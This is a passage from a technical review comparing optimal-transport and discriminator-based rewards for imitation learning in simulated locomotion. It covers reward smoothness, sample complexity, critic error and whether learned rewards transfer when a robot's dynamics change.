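| AMP discriminator | 0.478 | 0.000 |
| Distance from averaged expert frame | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sinkhorn score, computed directly | 0.518 | −0.021 |
| Network fitted to the Sinkhorn score only | 0.776 | 0.047 |
| FMP | 0.727 | 0.338 |

AMP's discriminator reward failed when the robot started far from the demonstration, as the non-overlap argument predicts. But two of the transport rewards also failed there, so a reward that measures distance isn't enough by itself. Only FMP produced a reasonable walking speed from the default pose, though the robot fell in 129 of 1,024 test episodes. Zou and colleagues used one training seed and do not attribute AMP's failure to a saturated discriminator alone. AMP's discriminator also had a gradient penalty, so regularisation does not always solve the problem.

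### Small changes of state, sudden changes of plan

Under a transport plan θ over T learner steps, the reward rₜ is minus the cost of moving that step's mass. Keep the plan fixed and move the learner's state xₜ by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality, its distance from each expert state changes by at most δ. The entries in its row of the plan sum to 1/T, so

|change in rₜ| ≤ Σⱼ δ θₜⱼ = δ/T

The reward therefore changes gradually as long as the transport plan stays fixed. The factor 1/T adds no real smoothness because it only rescales every reward by the same amount. A Wasserstein critic has the same kind of guarantee because its slope is limited.

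The bound holds in the units of the ground cost, which may differ from those of the state. For example, the square-root cost in OOPS rises by 0.1 when the learner moves 0.01 away from a perfect match. A squared distance has the opposite problem because it changes slowly near a match and increasingly fast farther away.

A change in the transport plan can make the reward jump. Suppose the expert's two states are at 0 and 10 metres. The learner has one state, A, at 4 metres and another, B, that moves from 3.9 to 4.1 metres.

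| | B at 3.9 m | B at 4.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for B | 0 m | 10 m |
| Reward for B | −1.95 | −2.95 |
| Best match for A | 10 m | 0 m |
| Reward for A | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | −4.95 | −4.95 |

With a fixed plan, B's reward could have changed by at most 0.2/2 = 0.1. Instead it drops by 1, and A's reward rises by 1 although A has not moved, so the total stays the same. In general, moving one state by δ changes the optimal total by at most δ/T, because the old plan is still valid after the move. The Wasserstein distance is therefore smooth even where the single-step rewards, which reinforcement learning trains on, are not.

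Even the total cost can jump with PWIL's greedy plan. Suppose the expert's states are still at 0 and 10 metres, and the learner visits 4.9 metres and then 0. The greedy plan matches 4.9 with 0, which leaves 10 for the second state, and the total cost is 7.45. If the learner's first state is at 5.1 metres instead, the plan matches it with 10, the second state gets an exact match, and the total cost is 2.45.

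Entropic smoothing turns these jumps into steep slopes. In the table's example, a Sinkhorn plan with ε = 1 changes B's reward only from −2.47 to −2.52. With ε = 0.05, the reward falls from −2.08 to −2.84, so most of the jump remains. A larger ε gives a more gradual reward, but only because it spreads each learner state's mass over both expert states.

Between updates, a discriminator or critic avoids this problem because its output depends only on the current state or transition. If its slope is also limited, it is smoother in this respect than a reward from a transport plan. Without a limit, it can be extremely steep. For example, if the expert is at 0 and the learner is 10 centimetres away, a perfect discriminator has to fall from 1 to 0 within that distance.

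### Rewards that change during training

Replacing a discriminator with a Wasserstein critic does not make the reward stable, because both need refitting as the policy changes. Suppose the expert stands at 5 metres and the learner at 4. A critic that rises by one per metre is optimal, and it gives 6 metres a higher reward than 4. If the learner follows this reward to 6 metres, the refitted critic must slope down between 5 and 6. A straight line that slopes down everywhere is now optimal, and it gives 4 metres a higher reward than 6. A slope-limited discriminator can reverse in the same way. A transport plan with a fixed distance function gives both positions a cost of 1 before and after the learner moves.

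Even with a fixed distance, a reward from a transport plan depends on the rest of the episode, as A's did when B moved. Cândido Ramos and colleagues note that in FOCUS, a later action can change the reward for an earlier step because both steps belong to the same plan. Since a state then has no fixed reward, the network that estimates future rewards can learn only an approximation.

FMP is an intermediate case. Zou and colleagues refit its reward network 128 times after each batch of experience and average the network's weights over those updates to reduce noise. They then rescale the scores using the batch's median and spread. A state's reward can therefore change when either the network or the other states in the batch change.

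*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* provides some evidence that a discriminator that has not yet settled harms the learner's policy. Agents that started from a cloned policy usually got worse at first, because training began with a randomly initialised discriminator and value network. The eventual gain from cloning was very small in most environments. Discriminators did best when they trained on as much of the learner's past experience as possible, which probably also makes them change more slowly.

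A direct test of stability would record the rewards of a fixed set of states throughout training. The spread of final scores across random seeds is a weaker substitute because it also depends on the learning algorithm. In Cândido Ramos and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the 95% confidence interval for PWIL's average score ran from 0.70 to 0.83, where 1 is the expert's score. For a state-only version of DAC, it ran from −0.47 to 0.72. Both methods used the same learning algorithm, SAC, and six seeds. On Humanoid, PWIL again had the narrower interval but had a lower average score.

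### How many samples a distance needs

A transport reward usually compares samples, such as one episode and a few recordings. Two samples from the same distribution are almost never identical, so even a perfect imitator has a distance above zero. Stanczuk and colleagues give the standard rate for this error: with n samples in d dimensions, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/d)

Halving the error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is about 2,000 times as many in 11 dimensions (the size of Hopper's state) and about a million in 20.

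Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the same bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions. The true distance was zero, but even samples of 10,000 points gave a very poor estimate. By extrapolation, an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples.

Locomotion is probably easier than this, because the difficulty depends on the dimension of the region where the data lie, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. The states of a steady run lie close to a single closed loop, however many joints the body has.

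Sampling error can also favour the wrong learner. In the same kind of test, above about 15 dimensions, a random sample was closer on average to repeated copies of the distribution's mean than to a second random sample. In many dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the mean, and with few samples even the best matching does not pair points closely enough to offset this. In imitation, a learner that holds an average pose could therefore score better than one that moves like the expert.

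An ideal discriminator does even worse, because two finite samples of continuous states almost never share a point, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is therefore log 2 whatever the sample size. A regularised discriminator avoids this because it cannot fully separate points that lie close together, but it can still overfit a small set of demonstrations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, discriminators trained on human demonstrations benefited more from regularisation, smaller networks and lower learning rates than those trained on synthetic ones.

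Entropic smoothing greatly reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the transport distance. When ε is large, the error of the debiased Sinkhorn divergence shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) in any dimension, where n is the sample size. In Stanczuk and colleagues' 20-dimensional test with ε = 100, samples of 500 points were enough to bring the estimate close to zero.

The drawback of a larger ε is a less selective comparison. As ε grows, the debiased divergence approaches the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of points within each sample to the average similarity between the samples. In this limit, the divergence no longer depends on which learner state matches which expert state.

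Zou and colleagues' averaged-frame reward shows how a diffuse match can fail. Each target averaged the equivalent of about 218 to 240 of the 256 expert frames. These frames came from different stages of the stride, so their leg movements largely cancelled out. The average kept a forward speed of about 0.84 metres per second but lost 87% to 90% of the leg speed, so the robot was in effect rewarded for moving forward with its legs nearly still.

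### Critics that misjudge the distance

Methods that train a critic have another source of error: the critic may be far from the best one even for the available samples. Stanczuk and colleagues tested this with two fixed sets of 10,000 images. Using an exact solver, they computed a Wasserstein distance of 41.21 between the sets. They then trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates and corrected for any violation of the slope limit. The critics' estimates were about a tenth of the true distance.

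This task was easier than training a critic in practice, where the generator keeps changing and the critic typically gets at most ten updates per round. Even with points in a plane, where sampling error is small, the true distance at the end of GAN training was 6.9 times the estimate.

A reward can be useful even if it estimates the distance poorly. When Stanczuk and colleagues used a method that estimated the distance between batches much more accurately, the generated faces became blurry. They blame the ground cost, because pixel-by-pixel distance is a bad measure of how alike two faces look. They argue that ordinary critics succeed partly because they don't reproduce that distance faithfully. Their argument may not apply to joint angles and speeds, where Euclidean distance is more meaningful. Still, a critic's output is not a reliable measure of how closely a learner has matched the expert.

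*Noise-Guided Transport* (NGT; Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) shows that a slope-limited critic can work with very little data. NGT trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on expert data and to differ from them on learner data. The mismatch between the two networks acts as the critic. It should be small at states like the expert's, so the reward is exp(−mismatch). NGT did well on simulated humanoid tasks with as few as 20 expert transitions. Among the baselines, only a discriminator built from a diffusion model made progress on these tasks.

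Blondé and colleagues also prove that the critic's loss on a finite sample is likely to be close to its true value. The guarantee depends on the slope limit and on the size of the region that contains the data. However, estimating the loss of a given critic is much easier than finding the best critic, which Stanczuk and colleagues point out is the step that requires enormous samples.

### The same learning algorithm with different rewards

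Many comparisons, including the original test of PWIL against DAC, change both the reward and the learning algorithm. The 2026 experiments by Cândido Ramos and colleagues come closer to isolating the reward, because PWIL, DAC and OPOLO all learned from state transitions, using SAC and networks of the same width. OPOLO also uses an inverse dynamics model, so DAC is the cleaner comparison with PWIL. The table also includes LWAIL, which trains a Wasserstein critic, and GAIfO, Torabi and colleagues' discriminator method, but these two used other learning algorithms. A score of 1 equals the expert's average.

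| Method | Reward | Learning algorithm | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Muscle-driven humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWIL | Greedy plan | SAC | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| DAC | Discriminator | SAC | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| OPOLO | Discriminator | SAC | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| LWAIL | Wasserstein critic | DDPG with TD3-style updates | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| GAIfO | Discriminator | PPO | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

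With SAC, PWIL's transport reward did clearly better than DAC's discriminator on Ant and probably better on Hopper, where DAC's results varied widely. It did worse on Humanoid, and neither method learned to control the muscle-driven body. On Hopper, a discriminator with PPO scored as well as PWIL with SAC and far better than DAC's discriminator with SAC. So on Hopper, the learning algorithm and settings mattered about as much as the choice between transport and a discriminator.

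Zou and colleagues also kept the learning algorithm fixed, and their results depended as much on how they built the transport reward as on whether they used one. The earlier MAAD experiments used PPO for both kinds of reward, and the discriminator reward mostly did better, at least when each reward came with an inverse-dynamics penalty. Chang and colleagues' ablations kept TD3 fixed but only compared different transport rewards, so they provide little evidence about discriminators.

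*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) compares imitation rewards using the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the same tuning budget for each. It includes GMMIL, which is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, but no transport method. GMMIL's reward is a state-action pair's average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's pairs, so it needs neither a discriminator nor a transport plan.

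GMMIL did best overall among the newer methods on four simulated bodies. On Hopper it scored 1,193, compared with 13 for GAIL and 445 for AIRL, and the ranking of the three discriminator methods varied across tasks. The learners had the expert's actions, and PPO limited the results, since on Walker2d it reached only about half the demonstrations' score even when trained on the true reward. GMMIL also needed over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the other methods. Its success suggests that a reward can benefit from measuring similarity directly, without solving a transport problem. In two of the four environments, tuning switched off the comparison with the learner's own states, leaving a reward based only on similarity to the expert.

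## Do transport rewards carry over better to changed dynamics?

The claim that transport rewards transfer well can mean that one set of demonstrations is enough to train learners with different dynamics, each of which gathers its own experience and gets new rewards as it improves. It can also mean that researchers can freeze a reward learned under one dynamics and use it to train a new learner under another. SAIL's results on altered bodies are relevant to the first claim, although they are partly due to its next-state predictor. They don't test the second, because SAIL fitted a new critic for each body.

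### A detour that transport rejects

Suppose an expert walks in a straight line from (0, 0) to (4, 0), visiting five states one unit apart. It crosses a trench that the learner cannot. The learner can only wait at the start or take a detour through (1, h), (2, h) and (3, h), also reaching (4, 0) in the fifth state. If the task is to reach (4, 0), the detour is the right choice however large h is.

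With straight-line distance as the ground cost, the optimal plan for the detour moves each of the three middle states by h, so the total is 3h/5. A learner that waits is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from the five expert states, which gives 10/5 = 2. The table also shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, in bits, so two distributions that don't overlap have a divergence of 1.

| h | Transport, detour | Transport, waiting | Jensen-Shannon, detour | Jensen-Shannon, waiting |
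|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.600 | 0.610 |

Transport favours the detour at h = 3 and waiting at h = 4, switching at h = 10/3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence slightly favours the detour at every h above zero, because it depends only on overlap and the detour shares two of its five states with the expert.

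That advantage is fragile. If the detour ended at (4, 0.1) instead of (4, 0), its divergence would rise to 0.8 bits and waiting would have the lower divergence, while the detour's transport cost would rise by only 0.02. Neither objective measures whether the learner completed the task. Accounting for distance between states helps only when being near the expert's states goes along with achieving the expert's goal.

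A ground cost that compared only horizontal positions would fix the example, because the detour would add nothing to the transport cost at any h. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024) allows this kind of choice by mapping each state to a more abstract goal and matching the distributions of goals. The expert's sequence of goals need not obey the learner's dynamics. But someone has to know that height is irrelevant, which it would not be for a drone flying under a power line. A cost based on reachability doesn't resolve the problem either, because the expert's three middle states never occur in the learner's data.

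The result also depends on the length of the recording. If the expert and the learner that takes the detour both rest at (4, 0) for five more steps, the waiting learner's total distance rises from 10 to 30, while the detour's stays at 3h. The detour then has the lower total whenever h is below 10. Dadashi and colleagues did something similar in their door task, treating the final state as lasting for the rest of the episode.

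PWIL's conversion of costs into rewards can also change the ranking. With unscaled coordinates, α = 5 and β = 1, the detour at h = 4 earns 10.9 and waiting earns 9.6. Even a very long detour earns at least 10, because its two exact matches earn 5 each and a bad match can't earn less than zero. But PWIL normally divides each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations. The expert's height never varies here, so any departure from the line would count as almost infinitely far. The detour would then earn about 10, which is less than waiting earns at β = 1 (11.7) but more than it earns at β = 5 (5.4). More generally, this rescaling gives the most weight to coordinates that the expert held nearly constant, and a learner with a different body may need to vary those coordinates.

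### Leaving some mass unmatched

One reply is that the transport plan shouldn't have to match every state. If the learner can't cross the trench, there is little point in penalising it for missing the middle of the expert's path. Zhu and colleagues describe two relaxations for data that a method should not match in full. Partial transport moves only a chosen share of the mass. Unbalanced transport lets the plan create or remove mass but adds a penalty for doing so.

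The next table applies partial transport to the detour.

| Share of mass matched | Cost of detour | Cost of waiting | Detour wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 0 | 0.2 | at every h above zero |
| 3/5 | h/5 | 0.6 | below h = 3 |
| 4/5 | 2h/5 | 1.2 | below h = 3 |
| All | 3h/5 | 2.0 | below h = 10/3 |

Matching two fifths of the mass solves the problem because the detour shares exactly that much with the expert. Matching three or four fifths makes the problem slightly worse than it is under ordinary transport, because the relaxation also leaves out the waiting learner's largest distances. The designer therefore has to know roughly how much of the demonstration the learner can reproduce.

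Ignoring mass can also leave a failed learner unpenalized. A learner that takes the expert's first step, then wanders off and never returns, has matched two of the five states. If only two fifths of the mass must be matched, its transport cost is zero, the same as for a learner that reaches the goal.

Unbalanced transport avoids fixing the share in advance. In a simple version, the plan may leave a pair of states unmatched for a flat price κ per unit of mass, which amounts to capping every distance at κ. The detour then costs at most 3κ/5. With κ = 2, that is 1.2 at most, while waiting costs (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.4. The detour wins at every h as long as κ is below 3. (Zhu and colleagues give a more common version, which replaces the flat price with a Kullback-Leibler penalty.)

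With the cap, a learner 10 units from every expert state receives the same penalty as one 5 units away, so the reward no longer guides it from a distance. That guidance was the main reason to prefer transport over a discriminator. As κ shrinks, the objective approaches a count of exact overlaps. Both relaxations are reasonable tools for changed dynamics, but each adds a parameter that is hard to set without a task reward. Zhu and colleagues list handling mismatched mass in a principled way among the field's open problems.

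### Is the expert's path the wrong target?

A deeper objection is to using the expert's occupancy as the target. If the learner can't reproduce that occupancy, the closest one it can achieve may not be the best for the task, no matter how the distance treats unmatched mass. It may be better to build the target from behaviour the learner has already produced.

Gangwani and Peng do this in I2L, short for indirect imitation learning, which they introduced in 2020. The learner imitates a small buffer of its own best episodes, and the expert's recording serves only to choose them. In each round, I2L does the following:

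1. It runs the current policy and collects new episodes.
2. It trains a Wasserstein critic to separate the expert's states from the states in the buffer.
3. It scores each episode by the critic's average value over that episode's states, and lets a new episode replace the lowest-scoring one in the buffer if the new one scores higher.
4. It trains the policy with AIRL to imitate the buffer.

The buffer holds five episodes from the learner, so they are feasible under its dynamics and include its actions. AIRL can therefore work even though the expert's recording contains only states.

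Gangwani and Peng justify the design with an inequality. Let f be the score that AIRL learns for state-action pairs, and suppose its slope never exceeds L. Then

average of f over the expert ≥ average of f over the buffer − L × W(expert, buffer)

This follows from the slope limit, because f can differ by at most L times the distance between any two matched points. Imitating the buffer addresses the first term on the right, and improving the buffer addresses the second. The algorithm follows the inequality only loosely, because the inequality's W compares state-action pairs while the critic compares states, and two states can be close even when the actions differ a lot. Checking the bound required expert actions, so Gangwani and Peng trained separate experts in the learner's own environment. The gap generally shrank during training, but the learner had used recordings from different experts.

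The main tests used a single demonstration of 1,000 states, recorded under normal physics, to train learners with half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. The table compares their average returns with those of GAIfO, which uses a discriminator on transitions.

| Body | GAIfO, normal gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, normal gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
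| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L scored higher on all four bodies in half gravity and kept a larger share of its normal score on all but Walker2d. A discriminator on single states also lost a larger share of its score than I2L did. On HalfCheetah, doubling the density cut the discriminator's score from 5,974 to 923 and I2L's from 5,240 to 3,975. On Hopper, tripling the friction cut the discriminator's score from 2,130 to 810 and I2L's from 2,751 to 2,084. GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L even though they had the expert's actions.

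I2L's results are among the best for learning from states alone under changed physics. Transport contributes to them, but how much is unclear, because I2L differs from the baselines in three ways: it sets a target the learner can reach, uses the learner's actions and has a Wasserstein critic. The published ablation varies only the buffer size, which made little difference (even a single episode worked well on HalfCheetah in half gravity). Ranking the same episodes with an ordinary discriminator would have isolated transport's contribution.

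A feasible target does not fix a misleading distance either. At h = 4, an exact Wasserstein distance would still rank the waiting episode above the detour. The critic's scores can also mislead, as in SAIL. Suppose the buffer holds one waiting episode. The critic f(x, y) = x is then optimal. Whatever the value of h, it gives waiting a score of 0 and the detour a score of 2, which equals the expert's average, so the detour replaces waiting in the buffer. The refitted critic may be f(x, y) = −y, which gives the detour −3h/5 and waiting 0, so waiting returns. Higher-scoring episodes therefore need not be closer to the expert in Wasserstein distance, although Gangwani and Peng write that they are. In their experiments, however, the estimated distance typically fell during training, and a larger buffer could hold episodes of both kinds.

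Gangwani and colleagues built the target differently in 2022. Their method, AILO, trains a second policy, the advisor, for the learner to imitate. The advisor starts from the expert's states and picks actions under the learner's dynamics. Its reward is higher when the resulting transition is closer to the expert's, as measured by a network that outputs close to 1 on the expert's transitions and less on transitions further from them. This suits small differences in physics, where some available action nearly reproduces each expert step, but it is short-sighted when the differences are larger. In the detour example, an advisor at (0, 0) ends up 1 unit from the expert's next state if it waits and h units away if it sets off on the detour. If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, it would wait whenever h is above 1.

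### Correcting the reward for the change in physics

Researchers can also keep the discriminator but prevent it from relying on dynamics. A discriminator can separate expert from learner purely by their dynamics, without assessing their behaviour. To address this, *ADAIL* (2020) uses a gradient reversal layer during training to remove information about the dynamics from the discriminator's internal features, so that it has to classify using the remaining information.

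Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, leave the discriminator's information alone and add a correction to the reward. Their method, DYNAIL, uses

r = log D − log(1 − D) + ηΦ

where Φ = log P_E(s′ | s, a) − log P_L(s′ | s, a). P_E gives the probability of the next state under the expert's dynamics, P_L gives it under the learner's, and η sets the strength of the correction. If an action has the same effect for both, Φ is zero. If it has an effect that would be unlikely for the expert, Φ is negative. The correction therefore steers the learner toward behaviour on which the two dynamics agree. With a broken joint, for example, it should favour movements that hardly depend on that joint.

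DYNAIL estimates Φ without modeling either dynamics. It trains two classifiers to tell expert data from learner data, one using (s, a, s′) and the other using only (s, a). The estimate is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's, which leaves the information that the next state adds.

The method needs the expert's actions, so it is not state-only. It also assumes that every transition the learner can make is possible for the expert. The five-cell corridor breaks that assumption because at full speed the expert moves two cells and the learner one. Every full-speed move therefore gets a large penalty, while standing still gets none because it has the same effect for both, so the correction discourages progress. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail in deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, and they clip Φ to keep it finite. The method seems best suited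 to changes that affect some actions or places and leave others unchanged.

The DYNAIL tests fit that description. Each method received 40 expert trajectories and trained on an Ant with one or two crippled legs, a HalfCheetah with a broken joint or an obstacle behind it, a robot arm and a humanoid with one broken joint each, and a four-legged robot on a slippery floor. In the learning curves, DYNAIL did better than cloning, GAIfO, three versions of AIRL and the transport method GWIL in every altered environment. On the Ant, its lead grew with the number of crippled legs. With the obstacle, it also outscored a policy trained on the true reward. That policy had learned to run backwards into the obstacle because running backwards was easier, whereas DYNAIL's learner had demonstrations of running forwards.

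GWIL's worse performance is weak evidence against transport, because GWIL is meant for bodies without shared coordinates, and the expert and learner in these tests shared them. A crippled leg also violates the conditions of GWIL's theorem. PWIL, OOPS or SAIL would have been a more suitable comparison. In the newest test of a transport method with an altered expert, a 2026 experiment with a short-torso cheetah, LWAIL tied with SMODICE, which doesn't use transport.

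DYNAIL's theory is also narrower than its results. The theorem bounds how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the expert's when the policy runs under the expert's dynamics, but the learner has to act under its own dynamics.

Liu, Liu and colleagues' way of choosing η without a task reward deserves wider use. They train a classifier to compare each finished policy's transitions with the expert's, then keep the η that gives the smallest divergence. On the Ant with one crippled leg, smaller divergences went with higher returns. Transport methods need a similar rule for choosing β, κ and the share of mass to match. That rule could compare policies by a transport distance, but in the detour example it would choose the wrong setting whenever h is above 10/3.

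### A reward that depends only on the state

The second claim requires the reward itself to still work under the new dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed AIRL for this purpose in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from an older result on reward shaping, which showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. (This Φ is unrelated to DYNAIL's.) We therefore can't tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains such a term.

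The extra term is harmless as long as it uses the next state that actually occurs. But a learned reward that depends on the state and action encodes the expert's next state. In the detour example, such a reward could be highest for stepping forward from (0, 0), since that step brought the expert closer to the goal. If the reward is then frozen, a learner at the edge of the trench earns the most by choosing that action forever.

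AIRL separates the two parts. Its discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network h is meant to absorb the shaping, and g(s) is the reward. After training, researchers discard h and train a new policy on g alone. Including the policy's own action probability in the formula keeps f informative. When the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's π(a | s), so f still reflects which actions the expert prefers.

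Fu, Luo and Levine prove that the learned reward works under all dynamics if three conditions hold:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the learned reward also depends only on the state, and makes the expert's behaviour optimal under the training dynamics;
- the training dynamics link all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

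The learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant. They also prove that, conversely, a reward that works under all dynamics can depend only on the state.

The third condition matters for a learner that moves differently from the expert. Suppose the expert in the five-cell corridor can only stay put or move two cells. From cell 0 it can get to 0 or 2, and from cell 2 to 2 or 4, so the even cells are linked, but no chain connects them to cells 1 and 3. An expert that starts in cell 0 never enters cells 1 and 3, and nothing in training determines their reward. A slower learner has to cross both. If the network happens to assign them low values, the learner may never leave cell 0.

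The first condition can also fail, for instance when a task penalises effort. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) points out that AIRL and f-IRL share this assumption. AIRL also needs the expert's actions during training, which a state-only recording lacks.

### How well did AIRL's rewards transfer?

Fu, Luo and Levine ran three transfer tests. The first used random problems with 16 states and four actions. When the reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the researchers replaced the dynamics. The new policy was only slightly better than random when the reward could depend on both the state and the action.

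In the second test, a point mass had to get around a wall, passing on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with the restricted reward consistently led the new learner to the goal. The state-action rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, the reward was learned on a normal Ant, and then two of its legs were disabled and shrunk. A new policy trained on that reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It averaged 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had trained on the normal Ant scored −59 on the disabled one.

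This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer, but the comparison with GAIL favors AIRL, because the AIRL learner trained again in the new body while GAIL's policy had no chance to adapt. Running GAIL from scratch in the new body would have tested whether it can imitate the expert there, and training a new policy on GAIL's frozen discriminator would have tested whether its reward transfers.

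The restriction also lowered AIRL's score on a standard HalfCheetah, with no transfer involved, from 1,840 with a reward on state-action pairs to 892. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several later attempts to learn transferable rewards. One of them, receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning, also learns a cost that depends on the state, and aims to keep it robust to noise in the demonstrations and the controls.

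### What would a frozen transport reward contain?

Whether transport rewards carry over better to changed dynamics depends on the method. PWIL's reward has no learned part to freeze, so anyone can apply it to a new body with the same state coordinates. But applying it under new dynamics is the same as training a new learner on the old demonstrations, so for PWIL the second claim reduces to the first. The reward also keeps its faults, including that it favors whatever is close to the expert.

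The reward that PWIL or a Sinkhorn plan gives a state depends on the rest of the episode, so it cannot be written as a fixed table with one value per state.

A Wasserstein critic is a fixed function of the state once training stops, so researchers can freeze it. What it contains is another matter. The critic maximises the expert's average minus the learner's. If the two distributions match, that difference is zero for every function, so every function within the slope limit is an optimal critic, including any constant. Take three critics that are equally good for a learner that walks the expert's straight line perfectly, and use each as a frozen reward for the learner at the trench:

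| Frozen critic | Average reward, detour | Average reward, waiting | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) = x | 2 | 0 | Detour |
| f(x, y) = 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| f(x, y) = −x | −2 | 0 | Waiting |

A network may end up near any of these, depending on its starting weights, regulariser and last few updates. A gradient penalty would discourage the constant, but wouldn't favour x over −x.

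Xiao and colleagues rejected GAIL's final discriminator as a reward because it is flat when the learner succeeds. The Wasserstein critic may not end up flat, but any slope it keeps doesn't reliably reflect the task, so the objection applies to it too. AIRL avoids the problem by including the action probability in its discriminator, a term with no counterpart in the standard Wasserstein critic.

Stopping training earlier leaves the critic with more information, but not necessarily the kind a new learner needs. While the first learner still waits at the start, f(x, y) = x is optimal, and as a frozen reward it would lead a new learner along the detour at any h. It would also lead a learner that could move past (4, 0) on to (10, 0), because the critic doesn't encode where the expert stopped. If the first learner can never match the expert because its dynamics differ, the critic needn't become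 arbitrary, but it then reflects the difference that remains. For a learner on the detour, that difference is height, and f(x, y) = −y is optimal. This critic, if frozen and used as the reward for a third body facing the same trench, would favour waiting.

### Closeness is not preference

A transport reward is highest in the states the expert visited, but the expert may have valued only the last of them. PWIL gives an exact match at (2, 0) the same reward as an exact match at (4, 0), although the expert passed through (2, 0) only because it was on the way. If the expert rests at its destination, the recording puts more mass there, which is some evidence of its goal, but an expert may also spend a long time somewhere because it is slow or stuck.

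No method can fully recover the expert's preferences from the straight walk alone. The expert may have wanted to reach (4, 0) by any route, or to reach it without leaving the line. Both aims produce the same walk under the expert's dynamics. They lead to different behavior only at the trench, where the learner should take the detour under the first aim and wait under the second. The transport objective implicitly selects one by comparing 3h/5 with 2, and these numbers depend on the ground cost and the recording, not on what the expert wanted.

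*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Demonstrations under a single dynamics cannot reveal changes to the reward that come from shaping or that affect only unreachable states. Earlier theory shows that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. In the detour example, one recording of the expert facing the trench would resolve it.

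To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert performs next. Their algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the dynamics expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They also prove that, after n rounds, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's actions are recorded, so the guarantee doesn't extend directly to state-only imitation.

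The same idea could help transport methods. Recordings of the expert under several dynamics would show which coordinates the expert keeps fixed across all of them and which it changes freely, and a designer could weight the ground cost accordingly. The result would still not be a reward in AIRL's sense, but it would better reflect what the expert cares about.

No published experiment appears to have learned a transport reward under one dynamics, frozen it, and trained a new policy on it under another. Among the nearest experiments, Qi and colleagues moved trained PWIL policies into disturbed simulators and reused the reward only for planning. XIRL's learned reward worked for new bodies, but it involved no transport plan or Wasserstein critic. I2L and SAIL refit their critics while the learner trains in its new body. A direct test would save a Wasserstein critic at several stages of training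 under normal gravity, then train new learners on each saved copy in half gravity. It would compare them with learners trained in half gravity on AIRL's frozen reward or PWIL's recomputed one.
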